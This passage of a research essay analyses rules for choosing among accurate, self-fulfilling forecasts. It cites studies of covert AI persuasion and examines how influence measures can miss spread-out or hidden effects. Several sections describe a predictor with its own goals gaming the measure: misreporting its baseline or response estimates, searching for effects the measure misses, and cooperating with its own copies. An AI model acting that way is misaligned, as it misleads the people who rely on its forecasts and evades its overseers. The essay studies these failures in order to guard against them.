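In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of participants chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2 percent did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, depending on the version of the experiment, and the differences were not significant. So a sensible measure of influence, the number of books kept, showed no clear effect even though people's choices had changed.

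### Penalizing changes in preferences

The natural reply is to measure more variables, including changes in people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a user sees, and one that maximizes long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

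Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. Both score the items a user picks, one by the user's initial preferences and the other by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender serves as a baseline, much like a simple stand-in forecast.

The experiments tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users' preferences shifted toward those that would be convenient given the content they expected to see. The table shows the results for recommenders trained to look ahead.

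| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Engagement only | With the two added terms |
|---|---|---|
| the user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| the user's starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| preferences under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The engagement-only recommender eventually gave people items they had come to like but would have been indifferent to at the start. The added terms prevented most of this and reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

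So a penalty can act on something as hidden as a preference, at least when the users are simulated. But the final scores are sums of the same three quantities that training optimized, so they don't measure whether the recommender changed something else, such as users' moods or their beliefs about the world. Each new variable also needs new assumptions. To infer preferences from clicks, Carroll and colleagues had to assume a formula for how people choose between items. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real settings may not reward it.

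### Many small shifts

Even when every relevant event is on the list, some distances give a discount for spreading influence thinly. KL divergence, the average log ratio between new and old probabilities, is one of them. For a small shift δ away from a probability of 0.5, it is about 2δ² nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL divergences add up over independent events, so a total shift of s, divided equally among n events, costs about

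n × 2(s/n)² = 2s²/n

Doubling the number of events halves the cost.

Suppose a party is contesting 40 council seats and has a 50 percent chance of winning each, independently of the others. One accurate set of forecasts would raise its chance in a single seat to 90 percent. Another would raise its chance in each of the 40 seats to 51 percent.

| | One seat, 50% to 90% | 40 seats, 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|
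| Expected extra seats | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rise in the chance of winning at least 21 seats | about 5 points | about 5 points |
| KL divergence | 0.368 | 0.008 |
| Total variation, added up seat by seat | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total variation for the full list of results | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The two sets have the same effect on the party's expected seats and its chance of a majority. The KL divergence is 46 times smaller for the second set, so a rule that uses it selects the influence that is harder to see. A rule that adds up squared changes in probability also favors the less visible influence.

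A linear measure such as total variation removes the discount. For one yes-or-no event, total variation is the size of the change in probability, so n changes of s/n add up to s however large n is. But the designers have to calculate it for each event and then add up the values. If they calculate it once for the full list of 40 results, the spread-out influence again looks smaller, by a factor of eight.

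Adding up changes creates other problems. An event that appears on the list twice counts twice. Estimation errors also accumulate, because an error in either direction counts as influence. Suppose a list has 1,000 events and the error in each estimated change has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A forecast with no influence would then score about 4, ten times the true shift in the council example.

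Covert influence may typically produce small shifts. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without saying so. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

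Kalla takes this as a sign that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reassuring about covert persuasion in everyday chats, but less so about a forecast, whose readers have come for that topic and may number in the millions. A squared measure would also give very little weight to an effect this small. If people started evenly split, the KL divergence for the 21-point shift would be about 450 times that for the 1-point shift.

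### Groups that move in opposite directions

Suppose 60 percent of a country would get a new vaccine if nobody published a forecast, and a forecaster announces 60 percent. Uptake then rises to 75 percent in the cities, where people like to join a trend, and falls to 45 percent in the countryside, where people distrust the forecaster. If the two populations are the same size, the forecast comes true and its measured influence is zero. The rule therefore ranks this forecast above an accurate forecast of 62 percent that would raise uptake by 2 points everywhere.

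Measuring each group separately fixes this example, because the first forecast then scores 15 points and the second scores 2. Akbulut and colleagues found good reason to expect such differences when they tested an AI model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The results differed between countries on every outcome they measured. In the health and public policy experiments, Indian participants were less likely to become surer of their views but more likely to commit to an action, such as signing a petition. The direction of the effect also depended on the subject. Compared with plain information cards, a model with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate made people surer of their views about investments and less sure of their views about food supplements. Averaging the two subjects would have hidden part of both effects.

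The designers still have to know which groups to compare. Country and region are easy to record, but the trait that matters may be one nobody has asked about. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people who rated their own expertise lower were more susceptible to personalized AI arguments than people who rated it higher, even though those with higher self-ratings placed more moral trust in the AI.

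Small groups also make small effects hard to detect. Salvi and colleagues chose 400 participants per version of their experiment to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 2-point difference in every group would take about 10,000 people per version in each. However many groups there are, people within the same group could still shift in opposite directions.

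### After the measuring period

A newspaper that forecasts the chance of a bank run this month would probably measure its influence only over that month. Suppose its forecast of a 10 percent chance reassures customers so much that over the next year they deposit more than the state insures. The forecast is accurate and its recorded influence is small, but if the bank fails two years later, customers lose far more than they otherwise would have.

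Measuring over a longer period could catch delayed effects, but they must be calculated before the forecast is published, so someone has to simulate them. Lindner and colleagues point out that the result depends on what the simulation assumes the AI system will do next. One common method assumes that it does nothing, so an agent considering a jump cannot include its landing in the plan. If the simulation assumes that the newspaper won't publish another forecast next month, it may count a long panic that the next forecast would have ended, or miss one that that forecast would have started. Distant effects are also harder to predict, so a longer period adds error.

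One could instead make the predictor indifferent to anything beyond a short period, so that it gains nothing from delayed effects. Rubi and Johannes doubt that this would make predictions safe. If the predictor's objective includes the standing of its open forecasts when the period ends, a new forecast can change that standing immediately, however short the period is. Counting only forecasts settled within the period leaves less room for manipulation, but it limits the predictor to very short-term questions. A predictor that is indifferent to later effects can also still cause them.

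### The words around the number

If the rule selects a forecast of 10 percent, the newspaper can still print it under a calm headline or beside a photograph of a queue. It can publish on Monday morning or on Friday evening, after the banks have closed. The response map therefore depends on the presentation as well as on p, and each presentation has its own fixed points.

A predictor that controls the presentation can use it to lower its score. In the bank example with a 30 percent baseline, a neutrally worded forecast of 30 percent lowers the chance of a run to 24.6 percent. That forecast is inaccurate, so the rule selects a forecast of 10 percent instead. Suppose slightly alarming wording adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of a run after any forecast. The forecast of 30 percent then becomes accurate and has no measured influence. The rule now favors an alarming article over a neutral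 one, because the alarm cancels the calming effect of the number.

Experiments suggest that wording can strongly affect what people choose. In one version of Salvi and colleagues' study, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8 percent of participants chose a sponsored one. Persuasive wording raised this share by 34 percentage points. Choosing a sponsored book was more strongly associated with how the chatbot described the other books than with its praise for the sponsored ones.

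For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues collected political paragraphs that 2,939 people had written with and without AI help. Readers who did not know which were which judged the writers more opinionated and more competent when AI had helped. In a further test with 8,798 readers, AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted perceptions of the writer more.

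The way text is presented can also affect how much it influences people. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays on issues such as the death penalty, and some of the participants used a biased autocomplete tool. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of them. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the same arguments had less effect when shown as a static list.

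Screening the text for manipulative language is a poor way to detect influence. In their public policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3 percent of responses from a model instructed to use them and 8.8 percent of those from a model given only a hidden goal. The two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and actions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial with 233 people, similarly reports that AI agents with a hidden objective shifted people toward harmful options, and that giving the agents established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm.

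A better response is to allow only short answers in a fixed format, such as a whole percentage published at the same hour each day with no commentary. The predictor then can't choose a headline, tone or timing, but the number itself still has influence. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer, with no argument for it. They changed their own answer in about 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

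A fixed format also makes tricks less likely to be available, but it provides no way to detect them. Armstrong's low-bandwidth predictor avoided the cheating output because that output was 2.5 and the predictor could only give whole numbers. If the cheating output had been 2, the predictor could have given it. A bare number also leaves readers with no reasons to examine, so they can only trust it or ignore it. Having such reasons is what distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation.

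### Would readers notice?

Evidence suggests that people often can't tell when they have been manipulated, so their complaints about a forecast may not reveal influence that the measure missed. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7 percent of participants still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 percent reported any bias. About three-quarters of people who used Naaman's biased tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

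People can also misjudge what influenced them even when they are already skeptical. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, said they trusted the reviews more. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that people recognized more easily when an AI argument drew on their personal circumstances than when it adapted to their style.

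Warnings seem to do little to reduce an AI's influence. Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 percent who did so without a warning. Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned participants about the AI's bias before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,800 people who discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side, and found that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it affected them.

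None of these experiments tested a published forecast, and in most of them the researchers set up the AI to be biased or persuasive. Covert influence may be weaker than open persuasion, since Salvi and colleagues' chatbot was a third less successful when it hid its intentions, and Kalla's had almost no effect. But we cannot rely on readers to report covert influence, so finding it requires comparing people who saw the forecast with people who did not.

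### When the predictor supplies the estimate

The rule needs estimates of the baseline and the response map, and the most capable forecaster available to make them may be the predictor itself. A predictor that supplies these estimates can choose its own forecast. In the bank example, reporting a baseline of 36 percent instead of 30 would change the selected forecast from 10 to 60 percent.

Nobody could catch this error by checking the record, because the forecast of 60 percent would come true.

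An independent estimator removes the predictor's control over these numbers, but it can also be wrong. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate model of their simulated users on past behavior, then compared its estimates with the true values. For the engagement-only recommender, the model estimated a total of 8.91, but the true total was 6.33. It also estimated that the chosen items had a positive value by users' starting preferences, when the true value was slightly negative. For the recommender with the added terms, it estimated 14.87, but the true total was 16.05. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated the difference between them by almost 40 percent. The minimal-influence rule only requires a correct ranking, but two forecasts may be much closer together than these recommenders were.

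Choosing the lowest estimate also favors forecasts whose influence the estimator has underestimated. Suppose 100 forecasts are accurate, each would move the outcome by 20 points, and the estimates of that influence have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the selected forecast will have an estimated influence of about 7.5 points, though it would actually move the outcome by 20. With three candidates, as in the bank example, the estimate would be about 16. If the estimator was trained on the same data as the predictor, it may also miss the same effects.

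### Permitting manipulation and searching for it

The rule by itself may select a forecast with a large unmeasured effect, but it doesn't favor forecasts for having one. A predictor with a goal of its own would look for forecasts that score low on D and also advance that goal. Suppose there are 1,000 accurate reports, and their unmeasured effects follow a normal distribution unrelated to D. If the rule picks the report with the lowest D, the unmeasured effect will on average equal the mean of the distribution. If a predictor can instead pick freely from the 50 reports with the lowest D, the largest unmeasured effect it finds will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

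Whether a predictor would search in this way depends on what it learned in training. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-aware if it takes the effects of its forecasts into account when choosing them, and consequence-blind otherwise. Historical data contain no cases where the predictor's own forecast changed the outcome, so both kinds do equally well in training. They may behave differently only after people start reading the forecasts.

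A consequence-aware predictor that maximizes its score can be expected to search, because it scores higher when outcomes are easy to predict. A predictor that simply reports its estimated probabilities does not favor such outcomes. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the second kind. Both kinds of predictor have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizer also needs a further calculation that brings no benefit during training.

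Two features would make search more likely. A predictor that cares about its accuracy over all future questions gains from steering people toward questions that are easy to answer. A predictor that cares about how accurate a forecast turns out to be gains from using later forecasts to make earlier ones come true. Rubi and Johannes add that a predictor might do this even if it considers one question at a time, because it might reason that its copies will choose as it does and so cooperate with them.

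The need for people's cooperation may limit manipulation that is hard to see. A forecast that depends on their cooperation has to look acceptable to them, or they will not act in the way that makes it true. But people may not see that their own actions cause the bad outcome, or they may see it and have no better option, like an investor who sells because everybody else is about to.

Designers can accidentally start a search for effects that the measure misses if they train the predictor to get a low influence score, instead of applying the rule afterward to a list of forecasts. Training strengthens anything that lowers the score, including those effects. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender against their estimated user model, and it did not learn to exploit the model's errors. The recommender's estimated total was 15.15, and its true total was 15.52. But it could choose among only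 six mixes of content, so it had few options to search. A predictor that writes whole reports has far more options than one that picks from a few accurate percentages, so the case for short answers is strongest when the predictor may have goals of its own.

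## Is the accurate forecast nearest the baseline the right one to choose?

Even if a predictor has no goals of its own, someone has to decide which of several accurate forecasts it publishes. The minimal-influence rule is one way to decide, and the startup example in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* is a good test of it against its rivals. After the founder and her investors read a forecast of p, her company's chance of success is

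R(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

The accurate forecasts are therefore 10, 80 and 90 percent. The 80 percent forecast is unstable, so repeated revision moves a forecast to 10 percent if it starts below 80 and to 90 percent if it starts above.

If the predictor refuses to forecast, the chance of success is 40 percent. With that as the baseline, the minimal-influence rule selects a forecast of 10 percent. It would select 80 percent if the baseline were above 45 percent, and 90 percent if the baseline were above 85 percent.

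One could restrict the rule to stable forecasts. With a baseline of 46 percent, it would then select 10 percent instead of 80, and its choice would now switch from 10 to 90 percent at a baseline of 50. But with a baseline of 60 percent, the restricted rule selects 90, while a forecaster who started at 60 and kept revising would publish 54.2, 46.7 and 37.9 percent and end up at 10.

Unstable forecasts are a problem only when the forecaster keeps updating, so whether to exclude them depends on how often it publishes. In a one-off forecast, a small error near 80 percent does little harm. If the forecaster publishes 81 percent instead of 80, the chance of success becomes 81.15 percent, so the forecast misses by 0.15 points. Publishing 11 percent instead of 10 would miss by 0.5 points.

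### Which of Heitzig's complaints carry over?

Heitzig has four objections to reporting the whole range from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. One is that announcing the range may push people toward a different equilibrium, which is not a problem for a single accurate forecast.

He also objects that revision from the baseline may never reach the far end of the range, as when the baseline is 60 percent and the far end is 90. Revision may also fail to reach a single forecast of 90 percent, but that matters little because the oracle can publish 90 percent straight away. The forecast will be right, because R already accounts for how much the founder and her investors believe what they read.

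His complaint that the switch falls at an arbitrary midpoint applies here too. Choosing by revision instead puts the switch at a baseline of 80 percent, where the direction of revision changes. But because there are no accurate forecasts between 10 and 80 percent, any rule that selects a single accurate forecast must switch somewhere unless it ignores the baseline. The minimal-influence rule's switch is mild in one respect, because the influence doesn't jump. At a baseline of 45 percent, the forecasts of 10 and 80 percent both have an influence of 35 points. When revision switches from 10 to 90 percent, the influence drops from 70 points to 10. Under either rule, though, the founder sees a huge jump in the forecast itself.

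Heitzig's remaining objection is that choosing the accurate forecast nearest the baseline serves an outside objective. The natural reply is that the predictor has no choice to make if the rule is fixed in advance.

That reply fails if the predictor also estimates the baseline, since reporting 46 percent instead of 40 would change the forecast from 10 to 80. Choosing by revision is harder to manipulate here, because the predictor would have to report a baseline above 80 percent to avoid the forecast of 10. But either rule is easy to manipulate when the true baseline is near a value at which that rule's choice changes. If the true baseline were 79 percent, for example, reporting 81 would change the result of revision from 10 to 90, while the minimal-influence rule would select 80 either way.

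A predictor that also estimates R has more ways to manipulate the result. To make revision climb from 40 percent to 90, it could overstate the response to forecasts between 40 and 80 percent. Nobody would see the errors, because those forecasts would not be published. Heitzig lists this as an open question for his own method, since only the report the oracle actually makes can be checked against an outcome.

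His partial remedy would also suit the minimal-influence rule. One network estimates how people would respond to each possible report, and a separate search uses the rule to pick a report. The network is trained only for accuracy, and no learning signal passes back through the search's choice. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for skewing its estimates, though they may still be wrong.

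### Reporting a set instead

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set C of probabilities rather than choose one of the accurate forecasts. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle reports C. If C has one member, f(C) equals R at that member. If C is empty, which represents a refusal, f(C) is the baseline.

Requiring only that the outcome f(C) be one of the values in the reported set C is too weak. The range from 0 to 100 percent always passes, though it gives the founder little information. The sets {10%} and {90%} also pass, and since they have no members in common, there is no smallest set that the oracle could report by default.

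The stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. They may adopt any part of the set, C′, and act as if the oracle had reported only that. The set has to contain every probability that could result, and no others:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Adding values to C gives readers more parts to adopt, so it can add values to the right-hand side, F(C), but never remove any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that F has a smallest fixed point, which lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports it. The reported set always includes the baseline, because the empty set is part of every set. If the report has no effect on the event, the set contains a single number.

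To find this set, the oracle starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. For the startup, this gives 40 percent, then adds R(40%), which is 30.8 percent, and so on. The set must also include any limit of these values, or it would leave out the equilibrium they approach.

The result can be ragged. Heitzig assumes that vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chance of success toward 40 percent. The smallest set then consists of everything from 10 to about 26 percent plus scattered points up to 40. He therefore also considers a version that allows only unbroken ranges, and proves a simple result for it under two conditions:

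- R is continuous and never slopes downward.
- Announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would lead to.

The smallest self-consistent range then runs from the baseline to the fixed point you reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly revising the forecast. For the startup, that range is 10 to 40 percent.

The first condition excludes forecasts that tend to be self-defeating, such as traffic forecasts. The second can fail too. In Heitzig's own example, announcing a range of 95 to 100 percent leads to a 92.7 percent chance of success, although announcing 95 percent alone would lead to a 93.3 percent chance and 100 percent alone to a 95 percent chance. This happens only for very high forecasts, so the startup's range is still 10 to 40 percent.

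Giving a range makes the answer less precise. A founder who would carry on if her chance were above 30 percent can't decide from a range of 10 to 40 percent. The width of the range equals the influence of the forecast at its far end, so the answer is vaguest when publication matters most. With a baseline of 79 percent, the range would be 10 to 79 percent. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which must include every accurate forecast as well as the baseline. For the startup, that range is 10 to 90 percent.

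A range still influences people, but possibly less than an exact forecast does. Under Heitzig's assumption about vague answers, a range with midpoint m and width w leads to a success chance of

(1 − 0.6w) R(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Reporting a range of 10 to 40 percent moves the chance to 22.4 percent, which is 17.6 points from the baseline of 40 percent. Forecasting 10 percent moves it by 30 points, while reporting a range of 10 to 90 percent moves it by less than one point. So if vagueness pulls people back toward the baseline, a range can have less influence than the forecast the minimal-influence rule picks, for much the same reason that silence can. The rule must therefore require an answer, and this example suggests that it must also require a precise one.

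Heitzig claims only that the method leaves the oracle nothing to choose. The designers still have to choose between ranges and other kinds of set, and between the smallest set and the even-handed one, a choice he calls a real modeling decision.

### Choosing the least harmful forecast

Bengio and colleagues allow the choice if it follows explicit, audited criteria. These may include accuracy on fixed data and how close a forecast is to being self-consistent, as well as the predictor's own estimates of harm.

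Most of these criteria cannot separate the founder's three forecasts. The same predictor produced them all, so its accuracy on past data is the same for each, and all three are exactly self-consistent. The probability of harm can separate them, but the result depends on which harm the designers name. If the harm is that the company fails, the criterion selects the 90 percent forecast. Suppose instead that the harm is that small investors lose their savings, and that they invest only after a forecast of 80 or 90 percent. The probability of harm is then zero after the 10 percent forecast, 20 percent after the 80 percent forecast, and 10 percent after the 90 percent forecast, so the criterion selects the 10 percent forecast.

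The predictor produces the harm estimates, so auditors who confirm that the system followed its criteria may still not know whether the estimates were right. Bengio and colleagues prove that training rarely produces a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among equally accurate ones and training does not favor them. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute how rare dangerous predictors are or how much training favors them. Their argument also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, but a single wrong estimate could change which of three forecasts the founder receives.

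The table compares the rules on the startup. The ranges assume that the two conditions of Heitzig's theorem hold.

| Rule | Baseline 40% | Baseline 46% | Baseline 60% | Designers must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score among accurate forecasts | 10 or 90 | 10 or 90 | 10 or 90 | a tie-break |
| Minimal influence | 10 | 80 | 80 | baseline and distance |
| Nearest stable forecast | 10 | 10 | 90 | baseline and distance |
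| Repeated revision | 10 | 10 | 10 | baseline |
| Smallest self-consistent range | 10 to 40 | 10 to 46 | 10 to 60 | baseline |
| Even-handed range | 10 to 90 | 10 to 90 | 10 to 90 | baseline |
| Least chance that the company fails | 90 | 90 | 90 | the harm |
| Least chance that small investors lose savings | 10 | 10 | 10 | the harm |

With a baseline of 60 percent, each accurate forecast is selected by at least one rule. Only the minimal-influence rule ever selects 80 percent, the forecast that revision moves away from.

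Designers could also combine two rules by first excluding every forecast whose predicted harm exceeds a limit and then selecting the least influential of the rest. In the bank example with an 80 percent baseline, applying Bengio and colleagues' guardrail to all the candidates first would remove the 90 percent forecast, and the minimal-influence rule would then select 60 percent.

### Is it good for a forecast to have little influence?

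Staying close to the baseline is less attractive if the baseline is bad. Suppose that in an epidemic, people take precautions if they expect others to do so. Without a forecast, hospitals have a 70 percent chance of overflowing, and forecasts of 20 and 65 percent would each be accurate if issued. The minimal-influence rule selects 65 percent, even though the 20 percent forecast is equally accurate and would probably keep hospitals from overflowing.

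People often publish forecasts because they want to change outcomes. Perdomo considers influence a desirable part of social prediction, since we predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. In one of his examples, any forecast up to 50 percent makes the event one point more likely than forecast, and any higher forecast makes it one point less likely. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 percent and slightly more will be right on average. If the baseline is 50 percent, this also moves the outcome by only one point. But it leaves people as uncertain as they could be, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent would be off by only one point and would reduce that error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. But squared error doesn't measure which outcomes are more desirable.

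Medicine gives a more practical reason to want influence. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) study models that predict patients' outcomes to help doctors decide whom to treat. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it changes no treatment that makes a difference and so is useless for treatment decisions. They add that worse performance after doctors adopt a model can be a good sign, because it may mean that patients are doing better than predicted.

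But influence can also be harmful, as another of their examples shows. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those with the best survival predicted by a model. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, and the hospital withholds radiotherapy from them. But these tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients it would help most don't get it. They die even sooner, and the model appears to distinguish good prognoses from bad ones better than before.

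Whether the minimal-influence rule protects these patients depends on the hospital's threshold for treatment. In an invented example, the hospital used to treat everyone, and 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. If the hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 30 percent, forecasts of 20 and 40 percent are both accurate. The rule selects 40, and treatment continues. If the threshold is 50 percent, only a forecast of 20 is accurate, so the rule has to select it, even though the resulting loss of treatment halves the survival rate.

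### When accuracy itself does harm

The pneumonia case discussed in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) shows how harmful the accuracy requirement can be. In a Pittsburgh study, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors relied on the predictions and sent low-risk patients home, more asthmatics would die.

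A forecaster could try to account for the doctors' reaction and publish a risk that proves accurate. Suppose 5 percent of asthmatics die if doctors admit them and 25 percent die if doctors send them home. Without a forecast, doctors admit them all. With a forecast, the share they admit rises in proportion to the forecast risk and reaches 100 percent when that risk is 30 percent. The only accurate forecast is then 15 percent, which leads doctors to admit half the asthmatics. Publishing it causes ten more deaths per hundred patients than publishing nothing, but the minimal-influence rule selects it because no other forecast is accurate. A false forecast of 30 percent would cause no extra deaths. Zezulka and Genin argue that making a forecast come true in this way ignores its purpose, which is to help doctors decide whom to admit.

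In their unemployment case, based on a system in Austria, the main problem is the baseline. An algorithm predicts each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and caseworkers use it to allocate places in training programs. Some people consider training wasted on high-risk jobseekers, so they want to reserve places for those at moderate risk. But in an earlier study of Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get into the most effective programs, although they stood to benefit most.

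A jobseeker's risk of staying unemployed might be 60 percent without training and 35 percent with it. If caseworkers train people at moderate risk and turn away those at high risk, a forecast of either 60 or 35 percent would be accurate. If she would have a one-in-five chance of training without a forecast, her baseline risk is 55 percent. The minimal-influence rule selects 60 percent because it is only 5 points from the baseline, and she gets no training. The rule thus makes historically poor access to training slightly worse, while the forecast is recorded as accurate.

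Zezulka and Genin would give caseworkers both forecasts, 60 percent without training and 35 percent with it, and let them decide. A single forecast of high risk is ambiguous, because it may mean that the jobseeker needs help or that help would be wasted. The two numbers together show which is the case, and caseworkers can use them whatever their priorities. In the Swiss data, such estimates showed that training the workers at highest risk would narrow the gender gap in reemployment without raising long-term unemployment overall. So caseworkers who cared most about efficiency and those who cared most about need could have agreed on this policy.

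This is a form of conditional forecast, and where it is available it seems better than the minimal-influence rule. It assumes that publishing the pair does not change either number. Zezulka and Genin mention that this assumption could fail if doctors become complacent about a patient with good prospects, or if a patient overhears the forecast and responds less well to treatment. They consider such effects small when an official makes one decision about one person. A bank run has no such official. The newspaper could publish the chance of failure for each possible number of withdrawals, but customers would then want to know how many others will withdraw, and that question may again have several self-fulfilling answers.

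### A limit on influence that nobody chose

The best defense of the rule is that it limits how far a forecaster can move the outcome without anyone's approval, whether or not the baseline is good. The founder asked the oracle how likely her company was to succeed, not to decide whether it would. Neither she nor her investors chose between 10 and 90 percent. If the forecaster makes that choice on its own grounds, it exercises a power nobody gave it.

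On this view, a health agency that wants people to take precautions should campaign for them openly, so that the public can hold it to account. Zezulka and Genin's case against steering by forecast supports this. They imagine modelers who want to narrow the gender gap in reemployment and know that caseworkers in Graz favor people at moderate risk. The modelers therefore label more unemployed women there as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the change, stop trusting the labels and reserve places for people at low risk, who are more often men. The modelers can no longer rely on the response map because their steering has changed it. Choosing among accurate forecasts is a milder form of steering than using inaccurate labels, as these modelers did. But readers who learned that a forecaster had picked the number for its effects might still trust it less.

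A forecast can also be useful without having much influence on the event it predicts. A weather forecast tells people whether to take an umbrella without affecting the rain. Someone who reads that a startup will probably fail can turn down a job there, even if that makes no difference to the company. The theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues concerns forecasts that doctors use to change the predicted outcome itself, and the rule is least suitable for such forecasts.

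The defense is weaker when the baseline results from someone's policy. The jobseeker's 55 percent risk reflects years of decisions about who gets training, so a forecast close to it prolongs the effects of those decisions. If the designers know that a forecast of 35 percent would be equally accurate, they are also partly responsible for publishing 60 percent, and she could fairly complain that they had chosen for her too.

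One answer is to treat the rule as a default that accountable people can override. In the epidemic, the forecaster could show the health ministry both accurate forecasts, and the ministry could openly decide to publish 20 percent. The forecast would still be accurate, and the public would know whom to blame if they disagreed with the choice. If the ministry made no such decision, the forecaster would publish 65 percent.

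## How could influence be estimated, and where would the rule be applied?

The forecaster in the epidemic example knew that forecasts of 20 and 65 percent would both be accurate, and that hospitals had a 70 percent chance of overflowing without a forecast. A real forecaster would have to estimate all three numbers. Finding every accurate forecast requires knowing the whole response map, and measuring influence also requires knowing the baseline. But the forecaster publishes one forecast at a time and sees only the outcome that follows it.

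### Withholding forecasts at random

The most direct way to estimate the baseline is to withhold some forecasts at random. For example, a newspaper could toss a coin to decide whether to print each forecast it prepares. Because chance alone determines which forecasts are printed, the difference in how often the event happens between printed and withheld cases is an estimate of the average influence of publishing. If readers expect a forecast, the newspaper should print a simple stand-in when it withholds the real one.

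Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose this for medical risk scores. One of their examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If statisticians later refit the score to these women's records, it will underestimate how much risk such women face without aspirin. They would therefore withhold the score from a random group, the holdout set, and refit it on that group alone. They stress that women who were scored but not treated cannot replace the holdout set, because their doctors had seen the score.

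Women in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but if the set is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss for a population of N people need not grow faster than N^(2/3). At that rate, a population a thousand times larger has a tenth of the loss per person. They argue that not having a holdout set can be unethical, because the alternatives spread errors over the whole population.

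*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that a single holdout set can be compared with the other patients to measure the score's effect, as in a clinical trial, and can also provide retraining data that the score has not influenced. The counterfactual predictor of Armstrong and O'Rorke likewise learns only from forecasts that nobody reads, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows in a diagram that this removes its incentive to influence the actual world. Anyone who trains such a predictor already records what happens after unread forecasts, so measuring influence only requires recording what happens after published ones too.

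### How many forecasts would it take?

Suppose the event happens about half the time, and each group contains n forecasts. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of √(0.5/n). A common standard for experiments is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (in a two-sided test) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 percent power. To meet it, the true shift d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

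n ≈ 3.92/d²

Halving the shift therefore quadruples the number of forecasts. The last column below assumes one forecast a week, half of them withheld.

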